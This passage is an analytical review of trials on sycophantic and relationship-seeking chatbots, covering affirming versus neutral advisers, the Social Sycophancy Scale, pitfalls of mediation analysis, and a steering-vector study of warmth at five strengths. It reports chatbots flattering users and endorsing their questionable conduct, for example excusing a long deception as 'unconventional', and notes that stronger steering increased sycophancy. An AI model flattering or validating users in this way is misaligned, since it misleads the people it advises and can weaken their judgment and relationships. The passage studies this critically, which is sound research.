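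People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. The reported effect size, d = 0.33, comes from dividing by the spread of people's averages over several weeks, which is narrower than the spread of single ratings. Judging by the p-value (0.034 after correction), the usual calculation would give a d of around 0.2.

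The difference appeared early and persisted, which looks more like an immediate liking for a more agreeable adviser than a habit that builds up over three weeks. But users did feel more understood by the chatbot over time, and this feeling grew faster with the affirming one.

Satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The published d is 0.26, but the usual calculation would again give a value nearer 0.2. Time spent with other people did not differ significantly (d = −0.05), so the affirming group seems to have found social contact a little less satisfying without having less of it.

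This result needs confirmation, because the trial's preregistration listed satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Of the trial's four main outcomes, only participants' preference between the AI and people differed significantly between the affirming and neutral groups. People in the affirming group did not feel significantly less understood by other people, were no less aware that they might be wrong, and did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person (d = 0.09).

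The result also does not show whether affirmation harmed anyone, because that depends on how satisfied people would have been without AI. If they would have averaged 5.70, the neutral chatbot made no difference and the affirming one lowered satisfaction. If they would have averaged 5.51, the affirming chatbot made no difference and the neutral one raised satisfaction. If they would have averaged 5.90, both lowered satisfaction, the affirming one by more.

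The trial can't show how satisfied chatbot users were compared with people who used no AI, because only chatbot users were asked about satisfaction, in surveys during the three weeks. The group without AI answered only the surveys at the beginning and end. The trial therefore supports only a comparison between chatbots, in which affirmation left people slightly less satisfied than neutral replies did. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI assistants made people slightly less lonely. This is weak evidence that even a neutral chatbot does some harm, because their participants used AI mainly for work and the study measured loneliness instead of satisfaction.

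The researchers found that chatbot users had slightly better emotional wellbeing than the group without AI, though this result was uncertain. They found no difference between the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots. The advantage may have come simply from putting problems into words, since the comparison group had nothing to do between surveys.

A better control group would talk to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people discussed gun control with an ordinary, validating or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The control group had the same novelty and practice from using a chatbot, but did not discuss gun control. A trial of personal advice could include a similar group and give it every weekly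 survey.

### What people choose and what helps them

In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, in random order and without labels, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice than those who chose the affirming one.

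A company that selected its chatbot by this kind of test would pick the affirming one. It would make the same choice using the quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, even though the affirming replies made people less willing to apologise. The ratings in the three-week trial would also favour the affirming chatbot, because people found its conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Yet after three weeks their wellbeing was no better than that of people who used the other two chatbots. Preference is evidence that people enjoy something, and a pleasant conversation has some value of its own, but preference can't replace a measure of how people fare afterwards.

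Stanford University (2026) reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' research could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, which would make it harder for them to correct for flattery. This is possibly because the models seldom said outright that the user was right. When a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model called this behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A user might well take such a reply for a balanced opinion. In the three-week trial, people did notice that the affirming chatbot validated them more, but they may not have thought the validation excessive.

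A challenging chatbot might be good for people who keep using it, but it can't help anyone who leaves after the first argument. About the same number of people finished the three-week trial with each chatbot, but they were paid to finish, so the trial can't show how many would otherwise have left. A trial in which people could stop without losing money would measure both how many leave and how the chatbot affects those who stay.

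### The parts of affirmation

Affirmation can be divided into narrower behaviours. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). The final questionnaire has eight items.

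The table shows how each part correlated with readers' other impressions of the chatbot in the last sample of 295 people.

| Impression of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.34 | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| Trust | 0.02 | −0.34 | 0.25 |
| Quality of its information | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0.26 |
| Intention to use it | 0.07 | −0.23 | 0.32 |

Readers disliked grovelling and liked enthusiasm. They also tended to see a chatbot that agreed with the user as empathetic, so a trial that makes a chatbot more affirming will probably also change how empathetic it seems. Conversely, training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic.

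These are correlations between impressions, and a reader who generally liked a chatbot may have rated it highly for both enthusiasm and trustworthiness. The readers were also judging other people's conversations. Agreement had almost no link with their trust, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the affirming chatbot more after discussing their own disputes with it. People are probably more persuaded by a chatbot that agrees with them than by one that agrees with someone else.

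Instructing a chatbot to be sycophantic changed all three parts at once. In the second of the three samples, readers rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than a challenging one for agreement (d = 2.17), obsequiousness (d = 1.85) and excitement (d = 0.46). A trial that compares two such chatbots can't show which part caused its results. Rehani and colleagues suggest making a chatbot that is high in one part and low in the others.

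Checking that only one part of a chatbot's behaviour had changed might be difficult. Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the questionnaire to 838 conversations. The models easily distinguished the sycophantic chatbot from the challenging one. But they rated the sycophantic chatbot about two points higher on excitement, on a five-point scale, while human readers' ratings differed by only 0.4. The models may have based their rating of every item on how sycophantic the chatbot was overall. Such ratings would be a poor way to check whether researchers had removed the flattery and kept the enthusiasm.

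The items for "uncritical agreement" also measure only how much a chatbot agrees, so somebody still has to judge whether the agreement was appropriate. If a man says he has decided to stop drinking, a chatbot that supports him without objection will score highly, although most doctors would do the same. Rehani and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can be appropriate.

### When validation is part of treatment

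Therapists use validation deliberately. In dialectical behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people at high risk of suicide, the therapist tells patients that their feelings make sense in the circumstances while also pressing them to change. The reasoning is that people who feel judged may stop listening or leave. A therapist might tell a patient who has cut herself after a row that anyone would have felt abandoned, then spend the rest of the session helping her work out what else she could have done.

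This kind of validation accepts a user's feelings without approving of what they did. Research on sycophancy does not always make this distinction. An earlier framework by Cheng and others, as Rehani and colleagues describe it, counts affirming a user's emotions as a form of sycophancy, alongside taking the user's side in a moral conflict. The experiments on quarrels tested something narrower, because their affirming replies endorsed what people had done. Their results are a reason to avoid telling a man that he was right to shout at his brother, but not evidence against telling him that it must have hurt to be left out of the wedding.

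Some users say that affirmation helps them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and analysed those that concerned sycophancy. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. These reports come from people who chose to post, there was no comparison group, and a person can value a reply that does them no good. But these people were in greater distress than most participants in the trials, and a badly timed challenge might harm them more.

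The same forum has examples of agreement doing harm. One user with health anxiety asked ChatGPT for statistics about an illness. ChatGPT supplied them without question, and the user became more anxious. A therapist would probably have acknowledged the fear and been slower to supply the figures. None of the trials described here varied whether the chatbot acknowledged a fear separately from whether it supplied what the user asked for.

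## Whether feeling understood explains the effect

In the three-week trial, people preferred friends and family to a chatbot for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker among those whose chatbot affirmed them than among those whose chatbot stayed neutral. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, who ran the trial, attribute 59 per cent of this difference to users feeling understood by the chatbot (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026). The figure comes from a mediation analysis, which depends on an assumption that random assignment does not guarantee.

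### Two regressions and a product

Let T be 1 for people who got the affirming chatbot and 0 for people who got the neutral one. Let M be how understood they felt by the chatbot, and Y how far they leaned towards the chatbot, rather than friends and family, for advice. The usual analysis fits two equations, in which the error terms cover everything else that makes people differ:

M = constant + a × T + error

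Y = constant + c′ × T + b × M + error

The coefficient a is the difference between the two groups in how understood people felt. The coefficient b is the difference in leaning between two people who used the same chatbot, one of whom felt one point more understood than the other. The indirect effect is ab. The direct effect, c′, is the difference in leaning between people in the two groups who felt equally understood. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the total effect is c′ + ab.

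Ibrahim and colleagues report an indirect effect of 0.22, which is 59 per cent of the total effect of 0.37 and leaves a direct effect of 0.15. The confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.06 to 0.38, or from about a sixth of the total effect to all of it. To illustrate the calculation with invented values, if affirmation made people feel 0.55 points more understood (a), and each point went with a shift of 0.4 towards the chatbot (b), the indirect effect would be 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22.

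Many researchers used to look for a mediator only if the total effect was significant. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that a significant total effect is unnecessary, because a direct and an indirect effect can cancel out. For example, a chatbot might cheer people up by making them feel understood and bring them down just as much by keeping them from their friends.

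### Effects defined by what would have happened

Imai and colleagues illustrate mediation with an old example from farming. Fumigating the soil increases the oat crop, and it also kills eelworms, which attack the plants. To find out how much of the gain comes from killing worms, a farmer could in principle fumigate a field and then put back as many worms as it would have had without fumigation. Any remaining gain over an unfumigated field would be the natural direct effect of fumigation, and the crop lost by putting the worms back would be the natural indirect effect.

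For a chatbot user, let M(1) be how understood the person would feel with the affirming chatbot and M(0) how understood they would feel with the neutral one. Then Y(1, M(0)) is how far the person would lean towards the affirming chatbot if it made them feel only as understood as the neutral one would have. The definitions are:

natural indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

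Suppose a man's score for leaning towards his chatbot would be 4.0 with the affirming chatbot and 3.0 with the neutral one. If he used the affirming chatbot but felt only as understood as he would have with the neutral one, he would score 3.4. For him, the indirect effect is 0.6 and the direct effect is 0.4. Researchers can observe either the 4.0 or the 3.0, depending on which chatbot he gets, but never the 3.4. They have to estimate it from other users of the affirming chatbot who happened to feel less understood.

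Researchers who use the simple product a × b also assume that feeling understood affects the outcome equally with both chatbots. They can relax this assumption by adding a T × M term to the second equation.

### Random chatbots without random feelings

Estimating the missing number from other people works only if, among users of the same chatbot with the same measured characteristics, how understood they feel is as good as random. This assumption is the part of the method that fails most often. A coin toss can decide which chatbot a woman gets, but her mood, her liking for AI and the kind of problem she brings all affect how understood she feels, and may also affect whether she would take her next problem to a chatbot. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments*, warn that measuring a mediator, such as feeling understood, "breaks" an experiment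 by introducing data that nobody randomised.

A small example shows how badly this can go wrong. Let U be how much people liked AI before the trial, and suppose that

M = 0.5T + U

Y = 0.3T + U

M does not appear in the equation for Y, so feeling understood has no effect on where people want to take their problems. The whole effect of the chatbot, 0.3, is direct. But the first equation can be rearranged as U = M − 0.5T, and substituting this into the second gives

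Y = 0.3T + (M − 0.5T) = −0.2T + M

A regression of Y on T and M will recover exactly this equation, giving b = 1, an indirect effect of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and a direct effect of −0.2. The total effect of 0.3 is correct, but the indirect and direct effects are both wrong.

The error arises because the regression compares people who feel equally understood. If two people both score 5 but used different chatbots, the one who used the neutral chatbot must have a liking for AI of 5. The one who used the affirming chatbot must have a liking of 4.5, because that chatbot added half a point to the score. So the regression compares people who differ in their liking for AI, even though a coin toss decided who got which chatbot.

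Suppose, more realistically, that only half of the variation in M within each group comes from liking AI, and the rest from unrelated things, such as whether the chatbot happened to choose the right word. The regression would return b = 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.25 and a direct effect of 0.05. Researchers would report that feeling understood explained 83 per cent of the effect, and nothing in the results would look odd. A larger trial would give the same wrong answer more precisely. Imai and colleagues prove that, without the assumption about the mediator, the data are compatible with an indirect effect of any size in either direction.

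### How three explanations add up to 141 per cent

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 59 per cent of the shift towards the chatbot to feeling understood, 48 per cent to finding the conversations helpful and 34 per cent to feeling good. The shares add up to 141 per cent because they come from separate analyses of related mediators. Someone who feels understood will usually find the conversation more helpful and leave it in a better mood, so the separate analyses count part of the same effect more than once.

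Suppose affirmation raises ratings of feeling understood and of helpfulness by half a point each, and b is 0.4 for each rating when researchers analyse it separately. Each rating then seems to account for 0.2 points, or 54 per cent of the total effect, and the two shares add up to 108 per cent. If the ratings vary equally and correlate at 0.8, putting both into one regression reduces each b to 0.4/(1 + 0.8) = 0.22. Together they then account for 0.22 points, or 60 per cent of the total effect.

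The results also do not show that feeling understood matters more than helpfulness or feeling good. The confidence intervals for helpfulness (0.04 to 0.31) and feeling good (0.01 to 0.26) both overlap heavily with the interval for feeling understood. All three intervals account only for chance, so hidden common causes could still bias the estimates.

Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that greater certainty does not explain the shift is better supported. People randomly assigned to use the affirming chatbot for three weeks did not feel significantly more certain of their views than people assigned to the neutral one. A feeling that the chatbot barely changes is unlikely to explain much of its average effect.

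### The gap between the chatbot and other people

The affirming group was also less satisfied with its real-world social contact, by 0.19 points. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41 per cent of this to a narrower gap between how understood people felt by others and by the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by others than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the affirming group. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself explain the drop in satisfaction. They therefore conclude that satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to making users feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

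A partner who half-listens may seem worse after a chatbot that always responds attentively, but the gap would be linked to satisfaction with social contact even without such an effect, because it includes how understood people feel by others. A woman who quarrels with her sister, for example, may feel less understood by other people and less happy with her social life. Her gap will then shrink, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with it.

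This could produce the reported result by itself. Suppose that satisfaction rises by 0.4 points for each point people feel more understood by others, and does not depend on how understood they feel by the chatbot. If the two feelings vary equally and independently within each group, each extra point of gap will go with 0.2 points more satisfaction. The affirming chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.43 points, so the analysis would give an indirect effect of −0.43 × 0.2 = −0.086, close to the reported −0.079. In this invented case, feeling understood by the chatbot would also explain nothing on its own, as Ibrahim and colleagues found.

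After adjustment for the gap, the direct effect on satisfaction was no longer significant (p = 0.13). But about 0.11 of the original 0.19 points remained, which is more than the gap explained.

The timing is also a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues report measuring how understood participants felt by other people at the start and end of the trial, and satisfaction during the three weeks. If they calculated the gap from the final answers, they measured part of the supposed cause after its effect.

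All these measures also rely on people's own ratings. A habit of choosing high numbers has little effect on the gap between two ratings, because it raises both. But a bad mood could distort the gap by lowering someone's rating of friends more than their rating of a chatbot.

### Seeing a chatbot as humanlike

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, proposed a different mediator, anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings and consciousness to something nonhuman. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users had a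 stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

The mediation analysis starts with how much people wanted company on the first day, before they knew which activity they would get. In the Replika group, people who wanted company more saw the chatbot as more humanlike (a = 0.54), and people who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives (b = 0.30). The product, 0.16, is 57 per cent of the overall association of 0.29. The analysis does not use the comparison between Replika and word games. Since the researchers randomised neither the wish for company nor anthropomorphism, a confounder could explain either link.

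The outcome is also easy to misread. Participants rated how harmful or helpful their activity had been for their social interactions and relationships, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the neutral midpoint. Anyone who tends to avoid the middle of a scale would therefore appear to have experienced large social effects.

The word-game group's results suggest that something like this happened. Some players saw the games as somewhat humanlike, and those who did reported larger social effects, with almost the same coefficient as in the Replika group (b = 0.31). Word games are unlikely to have changed players' family lives by seeming conscious, so a shared style of answering questionnaires is a simpler explanation. It could also apply to Replika users, although the plain correlation was somewhat stronger among them (0.52 against 0.33).

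Guingrich and Graziano argue that the mediation is specific to the chatbot because wanting company did not predict anthropomorphism of the word games. That result may show who sees Replika as humanlike, but it does not show that this affects their relationships. They also suggest that the finding may be concerning. But people who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had helped their relationships, and anthropomorphism was unrelated to their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health.

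### What it takes to establish a mechanism

In *Understanding how and why psychotherapy leads to change* (2009), the psychologist Alan Kazdin uses smoking to show what finding a mechanism involves. Studies had established that smoking causes lung cancer before anyone knew how. Researchers later found that a chemical in the smoke damages DNA at the same places where the DNA of lung cancer cells is damaged.

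Kazdin's criteria for a mechanism include a strong association and replication. The table applies five others to the two claims about chatbots.

| Criterion | Feeling understood leads people to prefer AI for advice | Anthropomorphism leads to social effects |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: the mediator changes before the outcome | Not shown; the preference appeared early | Not shown; both come from the same three surveys |
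| Dose: more of the mediator brings more of the outcome | Mixed | A correlation, also present for word games |
| Specificity: rival mediators do not explain the effect equally well | Weak; helpfulness and mood do almost as well | Not shown |
| Experiment: changing the mediator changes the outcome | Not done | Not done |
| Plausibility: a sensible account of the steps | Good | Reasonable; people may carry habits from the chatbot over to other people |

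The evidence is mixed on whether feeling more understood makes people prefer the chatbot more. People who felt more understood did lean more towards the chatbot. But over the three weeks, feeling understood grew faster with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one, while the difference in preference stayed about the same. If feeling understood caused the preference, that difference should have widened too. The growth was small, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

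### Measuring earlier and allowing for a hidden cause

Measuring the mediator before the outcome is a simple improvement. *Pathways to mental well-being for graduates of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy* measured the two at separate times. Kazdin adds that researchers must also measure the outcome early, since it may already have changed by the time they measure the mediator. A chatbot trial could measure people's preference in the first week, how understood they felt in the second, and their preference again in the third.

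However, correct timing does not remove a lasting confounder such as a liking for AI. Adjusting for participants' preference before the trial would help, but they could not rate a chatbot they had not yet used. The first survey therefore asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly ones asked about the participant's own chatbot.

Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change the conclusion, which is called sensitivity analysis. In Imai and colleagues' method, r is the correlation between mediator and outcome among people with the same treatment, and s is the outcome's standard deviation divided by the mediator's, again among people with the same treatment. The researcher then supposes that a hidden cause makes the error terms of the two regressions correlate by an amount ρ, and recalculates the indirect effect:

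indirect effect = a × s × [r − ρ × √((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

The indirect effect equals the ordinary product a × b when ρ is zero and disappears when ρ equals r. For example, a hidden cause that accounted for 30 per cent of the unexplained variation in both the mediator and the outcome, and pushed them in the same direction, would produce a ρ of 0.3. If r were also 0.3, the indirect effect would be zero.

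Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw a version about the threat to public order were 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan than students who saw one about free speech. Greater concern for public order seemed to account for 0.51 points of that difference. This conclusion would reverse only if ρ were below −0.68. The most obvious hidden cause was conservatism, which may increase both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan. If so, it would make the effect of concern for order look smaller than it is.

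The case that feeling understood by a chatbot explains the effect is weaker. Liking AI would probably make people both feel more understood by a chatbot and prefer AI more, which would exaggerate the indirect effect through feeling understood.

Researchers still have to judge how strong a hidden cause might be. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) describes two things they need to calibrate because they can't estimate them from the data: how closely the hidden cause is tied to the mediator and how much it affects the outcome. They could compare the hidden cause with people's trust in AI advice, which Ibrahim and colleagues measured before the trial. The result would be more believable if only a hidden cause several times as influential as trust could remove the indirect effect.

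Modelling several mediators together prevents the double counting that led to 141 per cent, but it is still difficult to estimate how much of the effect each one explains. Feeling understood might make people find advice more helpful. The chatbot would then have changed something that affects both helpfulness and preference. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) explains that researchers can't separate natural direct and indirect effects in that situation without further assumptions, even if they have measured every variable involved. Random error in the ratings adds to the problem, because a joint model tends to underestimate the contribution of a mediator that people rate inconsistently.

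### Changing the feeling itself

The most direct remedy is to randomise something that changes how understood people feel and nothing else. Labelling a message as AI-written might do this, because people feel less heard by the same message if they believe an AI wrote it. Suppose the label lowered how understood people felt by 0.5 points and their leaning towards the adviser by 0.1. If it affected the leaning only through that feeling, each extra point of feeling understood would raise the leaning by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

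That condition is doubtful, because the label may also make people trust the advice less. In most chatbot trials, users already know they are talking to an AI. Researchers could instead keep the advice and the amount of agreement fixed, and vary whether the chatbot first restates the user's problem accurately or only in general terms. They would have to rule out other reasons for any change in ratings of helpfulness and mood.

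Kazdin also suggests "knockout" studies, in which researchers give the full treatment but add something that blocks the supposed mechanism. They could tell half the users of an affirming chatbot that it offers the same sympathetic phrases to everyone. If these users felt much less understood than the others but preferred the chatbot just as much, feeling understood would probably not explain their preference. If they preferred it less, the result would be harder to interpret, since the notice might have put them off for some other reason.

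Even a perfect manipulation can mislead if people respond differently from one another. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) gives a numerical example, which works as follows for ten chatbot users.

| Number of people | Feel understood by the affirming chatbot | Feel understood by the neutral chatbot | Effect of feeling understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | No | Worse off |
| 3 | No | No | Better off |
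| 1 | No | Yes | Worse off |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Better off |

In this example, affirmation harms more people than it helps by changing whether they feel understood, although two experiments together suggest the opposite. Six people feel understood by the affirming chatbot and four by the neutral one, so affirmation increases the feeling. In a separate experiment that changed only the feeling, six people would be better off and four worse off, so the feeling helps on average. Multiplying these two average effects suggests that affirmation helps people by making them feel understood. But the three people who feel understood only because of the affirming chatbot are all worse off for feeling that way, and the one who stops feeling understood is better off. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) also warns that experiments can't remove every threat to conclusions about mediators.

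### Choosing what to change next

The best defence of ordinary mediation analysis is that it can help researchers decide what to manipulate. An affirming chatbot differs from a neutral one in many ways, and testing each difference in a separate trial would be expensive. Adding a few questions to a trial already running costs very little. Kazdin describes mediation tests as a "screening device" for finding ideas worth pursuing. *Learning about Causal Mechanisms* (2011) admits the difficulties but argues that the subject is too important to abandon.

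This defence seems right if researchers use the analysis to narrow down the possible explanations, not to choose one. The randomised comparison can show which feelings the chatbot changes. In the three-week trial, it made certainty a less promising explanation and left feeling understood, helpfulness and mood as candidates. The link between each feeling and the outcome is weaker evidence, because a confounder can make a feeling that has no effect look important, or hide the effect of one that does. For example, if a chatbot offers more comfort to people who are getting worse, comfort may appear not to help even when it does.

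To test whether feeling understood explains the effect, the next trial could add a chatbot that describes the user's situation and feelings accurately but does not endorse what the user did. If people felt as understood by this chatbot as by the affirming one, but their preference shifted less, feeling understood could not fully explain the effect.

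## Relationship-seeking behaviour set at five strengths

Most of the chatbot trials so far switched a behaviour on or off, which can't show how much of it is too much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set relationship-seeking, which means inviting a personal bond, at five strengths in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have lived through things, reveals more about itself over time and appears invested in the user.

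The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained a steering vector on pairs of replies, one of which sought a relationship and one of which did not. The vector is a direction in the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding half or all of it made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting half or all of it made the model colder and more formal. Without the vector, the model behaved as usual.

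In the spring of 2025, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person talked to a model set at the same strength throughout. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made 20 groups of about 100 people. About 800 people had one of the two relationship-seeking versions, and about 800 one of the two relationship-avoiding versions. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91 per cent finished the study, with no sign that dropout differed between the versions.

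In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same versions and answered a survey about a month later.

### Appeal that faded and attachment that did not

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
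| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

All the differences except the one for helpfulness were statistically significant. But they are differences between a warm chatbot and one the researchers deliberately made cold, so they overstate what a company would gain by making an ordinary chatbot warmer. Kaptchuk's comparison of a warm acupuncturist with one who refused to talk had the same problem.

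Users found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Engagement fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly over half of the narrowing came from users growing to like the cold versions more. A company that compared the two in a single session, as companies commonly do when they collect preferences for training, would overestimate the lasting advantage almost threefold.

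Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress and use it as their main measure of attachment. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, which may have changed what the question meant to them. Someone might be indifferent to a weekend without the chatbot but sorry to lose it permanently, without having become more attached since the week before.

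At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or leave at once for the same pay. 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with 28 per cent in the single-session study. The rate was highest for the moderately relationship-seeking version, but it was also high for the coldest version, perhaps because people were curious how it would respond. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16 per cent felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

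Users of the relationship-seeking versions rated their AI 14 points more like a friend, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool than a friend. They also rated AI systems in general as seeming 11 points more conscious. Memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it.

### What the shape of the curve adds

With five strengths, researchers can estimate a dose–response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as the behaviour gets stronger. If λ is the strength, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), the curve that fitted most outcomes best had the form

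outcome = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For engagement and attachment, b₁ was positive and b₂ and b₃ were negative, so scores rose with warmth and then fell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attachment = 40 + 9λ − 3λ² − 5λ³. The five versions then score as follows:

| Strength (λ) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 33.0 | 35.4 | 40.0 | 43.1 | 41.0 |

A trial comparing the ordinary model with the warmest one would find a difference of 1 point, and researchers might conclude that warmth hardly matters. The difference would be 3 points if the trial used the moderately warm model instead, and 8 points if it compared the average of the two warm versions with the average of the two cold ones. All three results are correct, but each describes only part of the curve.

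In the real trial, the moderate strength of 0.5 produced the most engagement, the most attachment and the greatest wish for future AI companionship. The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers tested no strengths between 0.5 and 1. In the invented example, attachment peaks at 0.6, where the slope of the curve, 9 − 6λ − 15λ², is zero.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that very strong relationship-seeking puts people off the way an almost human robot does. This explanation fits the results, but the trial did not test it. Stronger steering also made the model more sycophantic, so people may have been reacting to flattery, which readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues disliked.

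The researchers also had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose every year, and the typical 2025 model scored about the same as the researchers' own model at a strength of 0.28. If the curve also holds for commercial chatbots, making them somewhat warmer would bring them closer to the strength that creates the most attachment. But two models with the same score can affect people differently if, for example, one jokes a lot and the other claims to have feelings.

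### Mood, health and the topic of conversation

People felt 2.9 points better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this benefit shrank over the month. The researchers also combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score. In the first version of the paper, the difference was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals make a large average benefit or harm within a month unlikely.

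The topic of conversation seems to have mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. In the first version of the paper, this difference was 0.09. With a difference of 0.06, a randomly chosen person from the politics group would be in better emotional health than one from the emotional topics group only about 52 times in 100.

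The researchers assigned topics at random, but the conversations differed in more than topic. In political conversations, the model had instructions to argue for a policy, such as a reform of the health service. People assigned emotional topics had to pick a personal concern every day and rate their satisfaction with that part of their life before and after the conversation. Being reminded daily of an unhappy marriage or a bad job could lower someone's mood regardless of what the chatbot says.

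The result also doesn't show whether emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good, so Kirk and colleagues compared each group with people who had discussed the same kind of topic in a single session. People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than those who did so once, but there was no such difference for emotional topics. The researchers therefore describe emotional conversations as a missed benefit (an "opportunity cost") rather than a direct harm.

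This comparison is much weaker than the others because nobody randomised people between the two studies. Both drew on the same pool of volunteers, but people willing to take part every weekday for a month may have steadier lives than people who sign up for one session. The researchers adjusted for emotional health at the start, which helps only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

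The latest version of the paper also contains a mistake. It gives the benefit of a month of political conversations as 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25. This kind of interval should be centred on the estimate, but this one is centred on about 0.16. The first version gave an estimate of 0.16 with the same interval, so the researchers probably updated the estimate but forgot to update the interval. An interval of the same width around 0.09 would run from about 0.00 to 0.18, although the correct width may also have changed. Until the researchers correct the figures, the benefit of political conversations is best treated as uncertain.

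Even a correct interval would not rule out harm, because taking part for a month also brought a daily routine, regular pay and a sense of contributing to research. Suppose these things raised everyone's emotional health by 0.09. Political conversations would then have had no effect of their own, and emotional conversations would have cancelled most or all of the gain. The researchers could not have distinguished this small harm from a missed benefit.

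### Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave every cigarette and enjoy hardly any of them.

On average, users of the relationship-seeking versions found them less engaging as the month went on but were sadder at the end of each week. Averages alone can't show that any one person changed in both ways, since some people may have become bored while others became attached. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant. One was for liking, based on daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and the other was for wanting, based on the weekly question about sadness. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down. The first version of the paper gives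 these shares:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

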